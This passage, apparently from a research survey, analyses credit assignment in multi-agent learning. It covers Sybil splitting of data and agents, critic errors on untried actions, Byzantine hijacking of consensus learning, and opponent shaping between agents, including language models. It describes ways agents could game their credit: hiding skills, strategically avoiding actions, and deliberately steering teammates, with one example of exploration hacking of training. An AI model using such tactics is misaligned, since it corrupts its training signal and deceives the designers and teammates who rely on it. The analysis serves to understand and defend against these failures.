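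The right threshold for calling two items similar also depends on the kind of data. On a set of small photographs, every tested threshold from 0.90 upwards removed the gain. On news articles, thresholds of 0.95 and above missed the near-copies and left a gain of 1.78. Burnat and Davidson then devised a way to predict a usable range before any attack. For a new set of images, their method predicted that thresholds of 0.78 or higher would work. The gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and disappeared from 0.80 upwards.

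### From sellers of data to learning agents

These experiments all studied sellers of training data, and no agent learned from the credit it received. Whether the results carry over to a team of learning agents depends first on who benefits from the credit. A seller collects the payments to all its accounts. If each agent trains only on its own credit, an agent doesn't gain by splitting into necessary parts under the Shapley value, because each part gets 1/3 where the original agent got 1/2. Splitting does produce a gain if an orchestrator trains on the total credit of its sub-agents, or if the training process selects networks by the total credit of all their copies.

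Some current systems avoid the problem by not dividing credit among sub-agents. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the sub-agents stay frozen while the orchestrator learns. Zhang describes a similar arrangement in Puppeteer, where the orchestrator learns which sub-agent should act next. Zhang notes that the sub-agents' skills never improve, which limits what the team can achieve.

The clusters also have to make sense for actions, not just training data. Two identical training examples are redundant, but two agents that independently reach the same answer may provide a useful check. The designer needs to know what the team would earn without a whole cluster. A data market can retrain its classifier without the cluster's examples, but a team of agents has to be rerun without the cluster, with the remaining agents able to react.

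Learning agents could also adapt to the defence. The sellers in the experiments used fixed attack methods, but a policy in training could learn to vary its sub-agents' output until the software no longer linked them. Han and colleagues show that slightly altered copies gain little more than exact ones under a credit rule that resists copying, provided the changes add almost no value. The rule's protection doesn't depend on detecting the copies.

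### Splits that leave no overlap

Comparing content cannot detect a seller who splits its data into parts that do not overlap. In the main experiment, a seller who did this under three names earned 1.60 times the honest amount with ordinary Shapley credit and 1.61 times with clusters based on similar content. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.85 raised this to 1.84 times because the software began to link unrelated sellers. Only clusters based on the true owners brought it back to 1.00.

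When two names produce different work, the designer can't tell from the work alone whether one agent controls both or two independent agents do, so other evidence is needed, such as linked accounts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looks for such evidence in a public registry where accounts rate AI agents. The registry stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still use other accounts. The study therefore groups accounts funded from the same source, removes the ratings it flags as suspicious and recalculates each agent's reputation.

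In a training run, the designer can record which agent started each sub-agent. The counterfactual can then remove an agent and everything it started, much as Green and Laffont treat a known coalition as one participant. This returns A's total to 1/2 under the Shapley value and 1 under the difference reward, however A divides its work. But these records may not show when an agent takes control of others it did not start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists such takeovers as another form of Sybil attack.

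Grouping agents because they seem related has its own risk, because separate agents can gain by making the designer believe they are one. Suppose B can work with either of two agents. Those two have a combined Shapley value of 1/3 when treated separately, but would have 1/2 as a single participant.

Yokoo and colleagues consider a method that doesn't require knowing who controls the names. They calculate the Shapley value of each skill and give every agent the total for its skills. If the return requires three skills and A has two of them, A gets 2/3 of the return whether it uses one name or two. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) protects groups of data owners in a similar way, by adding up the values of individual pieces of data so that regrouping them changes nothing. However, an agent must not be able to multiply the units that receive credit. If each message received credit, for instance,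 an agent could gain by cutting one message into several necessary pieces.

Credit for skills also gives agents a reason to hide what they can do. Suppose the team needs B's skill and either of two skills that A has. A's skills each get 1/6 of the credit, so A gets 1/3. If A hides one, the team can't do without the other, and A gets 1/2. The team return doesn't change, but the team loses a backup.

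*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) removes this incentive by calculating each skill's value once, with all possible skills present, and then dividing the actual return in proportion to those values. If A hides one skill, its other skill is still valued at 1/6 and B's at 2/3, so A gets only 1/5 of the return. The designer has to know every possible skill in advance, and the rule satisfies only weaker versions of the null player, symmetry and additivity axioms.

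## What if the counterfactual is only an estimate?

The tables so far list the true return for every combination of actions, including those the agents never tried. Designers rarely have such a table. Unless they can rerun the environment, they have to estimate the counterfactual term, usually with a critic. The agents' behaviour determines what data the critic learns from.

### What a critic learns from

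*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes a basic version of the method. The agents each take an action and receive a joint reward. The algorithm compares the critic's prediction for this joint action with a target, which is the reward plus the critic's prediction for the next step. It moves the prediction towards the target and uses the same comparison to update the policies.

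This cycle corrects only the prediction for the joint action the agents took. In Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, for example, each agent has 20 possible actions, and the critic gets no outcome for the 19 that the agent did not choose. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes two further difficulties. Each target contains one of the critic's own predictions, so errors can pass from one estimate to another, and the targets keep changing as the predictions change. The paper's method uses difference rewards directly instead of a critic, but it still requires knowing or estimating the reward for an action that nobody took.

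### A table with an empty cell

Suppose the agents in the two-methods game usually interlock. Each sometimes tries independent work, but so far they have never tried it in the same round. The critic has data on three of the four joint actions:

| Return seen in training | B interlocked | B independent |
|---|---|---|
| **A interlocked** | 9 | 5 |
| **A independent** | 5 | never tried |

A critic that predicts 9, 5 and 5 for the first three fits its data perfectly, whatever it predicts for the fourth, whose true value is 10. In the data, switching one agent to independent work lowers the return by 4. A critic built to treat the return as a sum of separate contributions from A and B would therefore predict that switching both lowers it by 8, to 1.

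The missing value also affects the credit for actions the agents did take. Let x be the prediction for the empty cell and p be A's chance of interlocking. If A interlocks while B works independently, COMA gives A a credit of (1 − p)(5 − x). With the true value of 10, this is −5(1 − p), which correctly pushes A towards independent work. With a prediction of 1, it is +4(1 − p), which wrongly pushes A towards interlocking.

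Moghaddasi proves the general point for a critic that can take any value in any cell. Adding an amount to the critic's prediction for an untried action leaves the fit unchanged, but lowers the credit of the action taken by that amount times the untried action's probability.

Rare combinations can stay untried for a long time. If A and B each try independent work in one round out of a hundred, there is a 37% chance that they won't both try it in the same round during 10,000 rounds. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions. A full training run in the wildfire simulator has about 375,000 team steps, so even if the team faced the same situation at every step, it could try less than 0.002% of them.

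Neural networks fill these gaps by generalising from similar actions and situations. This often works well, but the critic that predicts 1 is also generalising, and its error can't be detected from its fit to the data, which is perfect.

### What an agent could gain by avoiding an action

The agents' choices determine whether the cell stays empty. If the critic predicts 1 for that cell, its credit pushes each agent towards interlocking whenever the other works independently. Both therefore learn to avoid working independently at the same time, which is the one joint action that would correct the critic. A prediction of 20 would be corrected, because the agents would learn to try that joint action and the critic would then be trained on the actual return of 10. Predictions that are too low can therefore last much longer than predictions that are too high.

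This gives one agent some influence over another's credit. Suppose A works independently only when it expects B to interlock, so that the cell stays empty. In those rounds, B's credit for interlocking is +4(1 − q) when it should be −5(1 − q), where q is B's chance of interlocking. A therefore affects what B learns by avoiding a combination of actions. Under COMA, A gains no credit on average from doing this, because an agent's average credit is zero even when the critic is wrong. A would benefit only if something else favoured the interlocked arrangement, such as a selection process based on difference rewards.

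If the designers use a critic to estimate difference rewards, an agent may be able to raise its own credit. The critic must make a prediction for the null action, and the agent may control when the critic sees that action. Suppose busy days and quiet days are equally common, with ten orders on a busy day and two on a quiet one, and agent B can always fill every order alone. Agent A adds nothing, so its true difference reward is 0. A can tell which kind of day it is, but the critic cannot.

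| When A stands aside | Predicted return without A | A's credit on busy days | A's credit on quiet days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On random days** | 6 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| **On quiet days only** | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

A makes its absence look harmful to the team by standing aside only on quiet days, and the team return stays the same. Showing the critic whether a day is quiet or busy would not solve the problem, because the critic would have no data on busy days without A.

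These possibilities are derived from how critics learn, not from experiments. Ordinary training on single episodes would not directly reinforce A's habit, because A's credit on any day is the same whether it works or stands aside. The benefit comes through the critic's later predictions, so A would need to plan across episodes, or training would need to select agents by their total credit. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies a related strategy in which a language model alters its exploration during training to influence the outcome.

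Designers can prevent both manipulations by deciding themselves when the critic sees an action. Forcing the agents to all work independently for one round would fill the empty cell in the two-methods game, and choosing absences at random would give A an average credit of 0. A large team has too many joint actions to force them all, so the designers would have to choose the ones that matter most for credit.

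### Checking a critic by replay

If designers can rerun the environment, they can compare a critic's credit with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Moghaddasi built the wildfire simulator FLARE (Fireline Learning Agents in a Replayable Environment) for this purpose. Its eight agents fight a fire that spreads at random across a 64 × 64 grid for up to 100 steps. FLARE can save its state at any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay from that point with a different action under the same random events.

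The shared reward and the replayed difference reward, whose scores appeared earlier, were two of four training signals that Moghaddasi compared. For each one, eight training runs started from different random seeds, and the resulting teams fought the same thirty new fires:

| Training signal | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| **Shared reward** | 26.6% |
| **Local reward for treating cells at or next to the fire** | 24.7% |
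| **Difference reward from one replayed step** | 20.9% |
| **Credit from a COMA-style critic** | 27.0% |

The replayed difference reward also beat the local reward and the critic's credit in all eight seed-by-seed comparisons. It kept its lead under harder rules for water and easier rules for firelines, where the shared reward scored 21.2%, the local reward 17.5% and the replayed difference reward only 11.3%. Giving each agent its own signal therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, since the local reward and the critic's credit do that too.

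The critic's credit brought no gain over the shared reward. In four of its eight runs, the policy had stopped changing because its action scores had passed a fixed limit. Removing the limit did not help. The retrained teams scored 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for the shared reward. Moghaddasi also trained the critic on replayed outcomes of some untaken actions, which partly fills the empty cells, but the score was still 26.9%. Those replays covered only one step, so a critic trained on longer replays might do better.

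Moghaddasi then tested the critics from the four runs whose policies had not frozen. At eight saved moments for each critic, the simulator replayed every agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire, sixteen times each. The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But their estimates of the credit for individual actions were 9 to 16 times too large. With 64 replays per action at earlier moments in the fires, the estimates were 20 to 42 times too large. The ratio grew because noise inflates the replayed credit, and more replays reduce that noise.

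A critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong, because one action has so little effect on a fire that even a small error in the predicted return can be larger. In Moghaddasi's measurements, a critic's typical error in predicting the return was roughly 80 to 160 times as large as the typical effect of one agent's action. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, none of the 20 actions changed the outcome in any of the 16 replays, but the critic still gave them different credit.

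The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although they received each agent's identity and type. The median rank correlation between agents was 0.98 to 0.99. It was just as high in untrained critics, so the agents' behaviour cannot have caused it originally. In a small trial with three seeds, combining a separate output for each agent type with the replayed outcomes reduced the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.30, but the burn score was still 26.9%.

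Replaying a single moment took 2,560 simulated continuations, and the results were still too noisy to show whether a critic had ranked an agent's actions correctly. For one critic, even 256 replays per action were not enough. The ranking matters more than the size of the credit because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. The results therefore show that the critics greatly exaggerated the effects of actions, but not how often they favoured the wrong action.

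FLARE measures error, but Moghaddasi did not test whether any agent had learned to exploit the critic's mistakes or keep them from being corrected. A good fit to the team's return is weak evidence that the credit is right. It also cannot rule out manipulation, because an agent could shift its credit by much more than its true effect on the team without noticeably worsening the fit.

### Estimates that agents build together

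Some teams have no central critic. Each agent receives a private reward, and the team return is the average of these rewards. The agents have to estimate that average without revealing their rewards, so they share the parameters of their estimates. In consensus-based learning, each round has five steps:

1. Every agent observes the situation and everyone's actions, and receives its own reward.
2. It adjusts its estimates of the team's average reward and future return towards what its own reward suggests.
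3. It updates its policy according to whether the estimates show a better or worse result than expected.
4. It sends the parameters of its estimates to its neighbours in the communication network.
5. It replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

If every agent follows these steps, repeated averaging combines information from all the private rewards, and the agents come to agree on an estimate for the whole team.

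*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) showed that one agent can take over the consensus process by repeatedly sending its own parameters and ignoring everyone else's. If four honest agents start with an estimate of 0, a fifth agent always sends 10, and the honest agents average all five numbers each round, their estimate rises to 2 after one round, 3.6 after two and about 8.9 after ten.

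In step 2, the honest agents' own rewards pull the estimate away from the adversary's value. But the convergence proof requires these adjustments to shrink towards zero over time, while the averaging stays just as strong. Figura and colleagues prove that every agent's estimates therefore converge to those the adversary would learn from its own reward alone. All the policies then settle near a local optimum for the adversary's reward. The adversary can also replace that reward with one of its choice, and so decide what the whole team learns to do.

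The proof covers linear estimates and a single adversary. A simulation with neural networks gave a similar result. Five agents on a 6 × 6 grid each had to reach their own target cell without colliding. After 200 training episodes, all five agents in the honest team reached their targets, but only the adversary did in the attacked team. The adversary's reward depended on its own position and collisions, so the shared estimate no longer gave its teammates a reason to reach their targets.

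This algorithm does not calculate a separate counterfactual term for each agent, but Figura and colleagues say that the analysis extends easily to a version in which the agents estimate the value of every joint action. COMA's baseline uses the same kind of estimate, so if an adversary controlled that estimate, the counterfactual credit calculated from it would also serve the adversary.

### Defences against false estimates

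A Byzantine agent can send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. A common defence is the trimmed mean. If up to H agents may be Byzantine, each honest agent discards the H highest and H lowest values it receives for every parameter and averages the rest.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows in a small example that trimming each parameter separately leaves a weakness. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one situation, and each receives 4 less in another. Their estimate has two parameters, one for the reward in the first situation and one for the difference between the two. A Byzantine agent keeps sending 5 and −10 for these parameters. With trimmed means, the honest agents' estimate for the first situation ends up above 3, the highest reward any of them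 receives.

The same paper proposes an alternative that reduces the attacker's message to a single number, which is compared with the numbers from other neighbours. Each honest agent calculates how large a correction a neighbour's message implies for the situation they have both just observed, then trims the most extreme corrections and averages the rest. In the example, this removes the overestimate.

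The guarantee depends on three main conditions:

- The network contains at most H Byzantine agents.
- It is well enough connected. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has to contain an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.
- The Byzantine agents' own policies eventually stop changing.

Even then, the honest agents' policies are only guaranteed to come close to a local optimum for their average reward.

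*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee that honest agents recover their average value if even one agent may be Byzantine. This holds even if every agent can communicate with every other and the Byzantine agents lie only about their private rewards. An honest agent with an unusual reward can look just like a liar, so a method that protects the team from liars may also ignore that honest agent.

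Hairi and colleagues also prove a limit on weighted averages. With nine honest agents and up to two liars, for example, no algorithm can guarantee that more than seven of the honest agents' rewards will count at all. If an honest agent's reward does not count, the team may learn to neglect that agent's part of the work.

Two papers recover the exact result by assuming that all agents are honest and an attacker can only tamper with messages in transit. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), the agents store a value for each situation and action. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), the agents use the consensus method described above.

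In both methods, agents pass on what they hear from their neighbours, so copies of a message arrive by several routes. In the later method, if an attacker can alter one transmission per round and two agents share at least three routes, the receiver accepts a value only when at least two copies agree, because the attacker cannot forge two matching copies. Two agents that do not share enough routes must share so few that neither accepts the other's values, because the average would be biased if only one did. Designers can check this condition quickly even in large networks, but no fast general test is known for the connectivity that the earlier method requires.

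In simulations of ten agents forming a circle, with one or two altered transmissions at a time, teams using the later method matched the rewards of an unattacked team. Teams using trimmed means or the single-number defence earned less, even though the networks met that defence's connectivity condition. But comparing copies cannot stop a teammate from sending the same false value to everyone, because all the copies agree. The attack that Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta described would therefore pass this check.

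### Why a central critic is harder to capture

With a central critic, the training program records the actions and the team return, and the agents send it no parameters, so they can influence the critic's predictions only by acting. In the two-methods game, A can keep the last cell empty, but it cannot change the 9 that the critic records when both agents interlock. In a consensus-based team, an adversary can corrupt the estimates for all four joint actions, however much data the honest agents collect.

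The remedies differ too. A central critic with an empty cell needs data on the missing action. Trimming and comparing copies do not help it, because they work on messages between agents. The impossibility result of Hairi and colleagues does not apply to a central critic as long as the designers measure the team return directly.

This advantage disappears if the critic relies on what agents report about themselves. Suppose both agents interlock but A logs its method as independent. The critic then records a return of 9 for a mixed pair, which would earn 5. The same risk arises when a language model estimates credit by reading the agents' messages. Designers can avoid this risk for actions the environment can observe by taking the record from the environment.

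## Can one agent steer what another learns by how it behaves?

Teammates influence each other's training even when records are accurate and counterfactuals are exact. When an agent deliberately steers what another learns, researchers call it opponent shaping, or shaping, as in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023). The "opponent" can be a teammate. Most experiments give each player its own payoff, but teammates who receive individual credit are in a similar position.

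### Looking one update ahead

The usual test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is always better in a single round. Over many rounds, players can do better with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

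A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment and follows the policy gradient for its own reward. Two naive learners usually end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learner called LOLA that anticipates the other player's next update. Write V_A for A's expected reward and θ_A and θ_B for the two players' parameters. A naive learner tries to increase V_A(θ_A, θ_B), while LOLA tries to increase

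V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B)

Here Δθ_B = η · ∇_B V_B is the step B will take if it is a naive learner with step size η. If that step is small, A's parameters move in proportion to

∇_A V_A + η · (∇_B V_A) · (∇_A ∇_B V_B)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, ∇_B V_A measures what A would gain from a change in B's parameters, and ∇_A ∇_B V_B measures how a change in A's policy would change B's update. LOLA therefore favours behaviour that teaches B something useful to A.

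With exact gradients, two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA learners, which mostly played tit-for-tat, averaged −1.06. When LOLA met a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than a pair of naive learners, but LOLA gained more.

LOLA requires its partner's parameters or an estimate of them from the partner's actions. It also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA, and it models only one update ahead.

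### Playing for the whole training run

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed these limits by treating the partner's training as a game in its own right. In this "meta-game", each move is a whole episode of the ordinary game:

- **The state** is the pair of policies that the players used in the last episode.
- **The action** is the shaper's policy for the next episode.
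- **The reward** is the shaper's return from that episode.

The partner updates its policy between episodes. The shaper, M-FOS, trains on its total return over 100 episodes, so it can learn by trial and error that giving up reward now changes its partner's policy later.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and its partner averaged −2.14, although the partner could have secured at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperating, then alternated between open defection and a policy that took most of the benefit of cooperation. This exploited the partner's updates, which always lagged behind.

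Two M-FOS learners averaged −1.01 against each other, which is almost full cooperation. Lu and colleagues got this result by first pairing them with naive learners, then gradually replacing the naive learners with other M-FOS learners. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes M-FOS as commonly exploiting naive learners but reciprocating when it trains with another M-FOS agent.

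### The Advantage Alignment formula

LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a cheaper method from two assumptions. Each agent learns to maximise its own return, and the probability that it takes an action rises exponentially with the return it expects from that action. Agent A's learning signal at step t is then

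a_t + β · γ · (Σ γ^(t−k) · a_k) · b_t

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k.

- **a_t** is A's advantage, the amount by which the agents' current actions improve on A's expected return in that situation.
- **b_t** is B's advantage from the same actions.
- **The sum** adds up A's past advantages and gives recent ones more weight. It is positive if the interaction has been going well for A.
- **γ** is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of distant steps.
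- **β** sets the strength of the shaping. It comes from the assumption about how strongly B favours better actions.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and β is 1, and A's last two advantages were 1 and then 2. Their discounted sum is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. If an action now leaves A worse off by 1 and B better off by 3, its learning signal is −1 + 0.9 × 2.61 × 3, or about 6, so A learns to help B. If the past advantages had been −1 and then −2, the signal would be about −8, and A would learn not to help. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

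Duque and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the partner's gradients, LOLA's correction can also be written as products of the two agents' advantages. They prove, too, that the correction is zero at a Nash equilibrium. It would therefore not move a pair that had fully settled into either arrangement of the two-methods game.

For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) adds one such term for every other agent. The researchers used the method in a simulated economy where companies can invest in limiting climate change. They first made the climate more responsive to this spending, so that companies' private interests conflicted with the common interest. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those with a reward for supporting climate-friendly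 companies.

The formula makes less sense for a team with a shared reward. The two advantages are then equal, so the extra term only multiplies the ordinary signal by 1 + (βγ × the sum). After a bad enough run, that factor turns negative, and training would favour actions that hurt the team.

### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the meta-game to language models. Both players were copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, which chose each action by writing a single token. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner updated after every episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to maximise its total reward. The shaper's prompt included a count of how often each combination of actions had occurred so far.

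They tested five games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, a player who goes straight beats one who swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, hunting a stag gives the highest payoff, but only if both players do it, while hunting a hare is safe. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper received an extra payoff for mutual cooperation.

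| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner | Type of shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | Exploitative |
| **Matching Pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | Exploitative |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | Exploitative |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | Cooperative |
| **Modified prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | Cooperative |

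Giving one naive learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce these results. The shaper also needed an objective that spanned several of its partner's updates.

Stag Hunt is the closest of these games to a team with a shared reward, because both players prefer the same outcome. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on hunting hares, but with one, the players consistently learned to hunt stags. The method was the same in every game, so the payoffs determined whether the shaper exploited or helped its partner.

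In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. Both players do best over time if they are honest about their hands and let the winner take the coins.

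| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| **Two ordinary learners** | 27.5 each |
| **Two agents trained on the sum of both rewards** | 49.9 each |
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 41.6 each |
| **Sum-of-rewards agent against ordinary learner** | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment agent against ordinary learner** | 26.2 against 30.0 |

The ordinary learners were honest about their hands but claimed all the coins. Agents trained on the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but ordinary learners could easily exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperating with each other but were harder to exploit. They also took slightly more than their share from unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1.

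Piche and colleagues then trained new learners against fixed partners. Against GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, the learner found ways to exploit its partner, including making false claims about which hand had won. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. An agent can therefore steer a learner even after the agent's own training has ended. Advantage Alignment training is not fully reliable, though, since two of its eight runs ended in greedy play.

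### Shaping without a special algorithm

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce shaping. They trained sequence models, which take the history of the episode as input, to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a simple strategy chosen at random. To do well, the agents had to work out whom they were facing and adapt during the episode, while their weights stayed fixed.

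This adaptation also made them easy to exploit. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became cooperative. If the agents were told whom they were facing, or never met the simple strategies, they ended up defecting.

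Even an agent that trains on single episodes can therefore learn to steer a teammate, provided the teammate adapts within the episode.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to serve as the agent's learning rule. After each match, their method, DUOS, uses this network to update the agent's policy from the agent's own experience. They trained the network to maximise the agent's return over 100 matches. Initially, 40% of the agent's partners were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers later added partners trained to exploit the agent. Once trained, the rule doesn't need the partner's parameters or rewards.

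In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS exploited a naive partner, which cooperated in 92.9% of rounds while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. With the same rule, two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. DUOS did not shape its partner in the Coin Game, a more complex dilemma in which players collect coins on a grid. The rule discovered there was almost identical to the ordinary policy gradient, probably because Lee and colleagues had allowed it only to rescale that gradient.

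### Counterfactual credit as a tool for steering

A shaper can also use counterfactual credit to decide whom to reward or punish. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) uses a counterfactual baseline to measure how much one agent's action changes another's expected return. COMA's credit is the special case in which the two agents are the same.

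Reciprocators are learning agents that keep a running balance of how much a partner has helped or harmed them. They receive a bonus equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of their own action on the partner. If the partner has raised a Reciprocator's expected return by 2, an action that raises the partner's return by 1 earns a bonus of 2 and reduces the balance by 1. If the balance is −2, the Reciprocator earns the same bonus by lowering the partner's return by 1. Because Reciprocators return both help and harm, the partner learns that helping them raises its own return.

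Zhou and colleagues warn that partners could manipulate the baseline if the Reciprocator updated it too often. A baseline fitted only to the latest episode would adjust immediately to a partner's new behaviour, so they train it on several past episodes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), whose method tries to change a partner's beliefs, found that results in more complex hidden-role games depended heavily on the quality of the critic.

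### What a steerer can change when credit is exact

Suppose two agents train on exact difference rewards for a single decision. B's parameters have no effect on what the team would earn without B, so

∇_B E[D_B] = ∇_B E[G] − ∇_B E[G without B] = ∇_B E[G]

B's gradient is exactly the gradient of the expected team return. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) makes the similar point that each unit of a neural network, by following the gradient of the overall objective, optimises a difference-based objective without calculating the difference.

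*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* goes further and states that actions which increase an agent's total difference reward over an episode also increase the team return. The documentation example is an exception because an early action changes the later counterfactual terms.

A therefore cannot make B's gradient point away from the team return unless it can corrupt the estimates behind the credit. But the expected return also depends on A's policy, so A can change where B's gradient is evaluated. In the two-methods game, B's advantage from interlocking is 9p − 5, where p is the probability that A interlocks, so A can teach B to interlock by interlocking in more than 5/9 of rounds.

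B's gradient is the same under the shared reward and COMA, so A can steer B in the same way under all three schemes. The schemes differ in whether A can gain anything by doing so.

### How long it takes for steering to pay

Suppose both agents train on difference rewards and work independently, so each gets a credit of 0. A then starts interlocking in every round, regardless of what it gets. A gets −5 while B still works independently, and 9 once B has learned to interlock.

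If B switches after K rounds, A's total credit after T rounds is

−5K + 9(T − K)

This is positive when T is greater than 14K/9, or about 1.56K. If B takes 100 rounds to switch, A is ahead from round 156 onwards.

B would normally change gradually. Suppose it follows the exact policy gradient on its log-odds of interlocking, with a step size of 0.1, and starts by interlocking in 1% of rounds. It reaches 50% after about 270 rounds, and A breaks even after about 418, which is 1.55 times as long. This ratio is almost the same as for a sudden switch.

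The less a shaper values future credit, the faster its partner must learn for steering to be worthwhile. If each round counts for 1% less than the one before, steering is worthwhile only if B switches within 102 rounds. A also does best by interlocking in every round. Against an independent partner, A loses 3.5 per round instead of 5 if it interlocks in only 70% of rounds, but B's advantage from interlocking falls from 4 to 1.3, so B learns much more slowly.

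LOLA would rarely find this strategy, because it accounts for only one update ahead. If each agent's parameter is its chance of interlocking, and both agents nearly always work independently, LOLA's signal for A is about −5 + 45η, where η is B's step size. This signal favours interlocking only if η is above 1/9. With a step size that large, a single update would raise B's chance of interlocking by more than 0.4 once A always interlocks. M-FOS could find the strategy because it trains on the whole sequence of updates.

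B has no incentive to resist, because its own credit rises from 0 to 5 while A keeps to interlocking, and then to 9. The team, however, loses five orders per round until B switches and one per round after that.

### Why the shared reward and Shapley values give no such motive here

Under the shared reward, A's reward falls from 10 to 5 while it insists, then recovers only to 9, so A never breaks even. A has a reason to steer in the other direction. If the pair is stuck in interlocked work, A can insist on working independently. Its reward falls from 9 to 5 until B switches, then rises to 10, so A breaks even after 5K rounds. This steering helps the team, as the shaper did in Stag Hunt.

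Under the Shapley value, A cannot teach B to interlock, because B's advantage from interlocking, 4.5p − 7.5, is negative for every p. A would get 7.5 if B interlocked while A worked independently, but A can only slow B's move away from interlocking, and only by interlocking itself. A then gets at most 4.5 per round, less than the 5 it gets when both work independently.

COMA's credit averages zero for every agent, so an agent can't raise its average credit by steering others. If B adapts within an episode, A's credit also includes the effect on later rounds. That effect is measured in team return, so A's incentive is the same as under the shared reward.

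### A game in which Shapley values reward steering

Shapley values give A no motive to steer B in the two-methods game, because B always learns to work independently. In other games, A can gain by making B depend on A. Suppose the two agents must use the same file format to work together. The team earns 10 if both use X, 9 if both use Y, and 0 if their formats differ. Working alone, B earns 8 with X and 0 with Y, while A earns 0 with either.

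| Choices | Team return | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both use X** | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| **A uses Y, B uses X** | 0 | −4 | 4 | −8 |
| **A uses X, B uses Y** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both use Y** | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

If A switches to Y and keeps using it, its Shapley value falls from 1 to −4. B then gets 4.5 for using Y and 4 for using X, so it slowly learns to use Y, and A's credit rises to 4.5. Compared with its original credit, A loses 5 per round until B switches and gains 3.5 per round afterwards. If B takes K rounds to switch, A breaks even after about 2.43K rounds in total. The team return falls from 10 to 0, then recovers to 9 when B switches.

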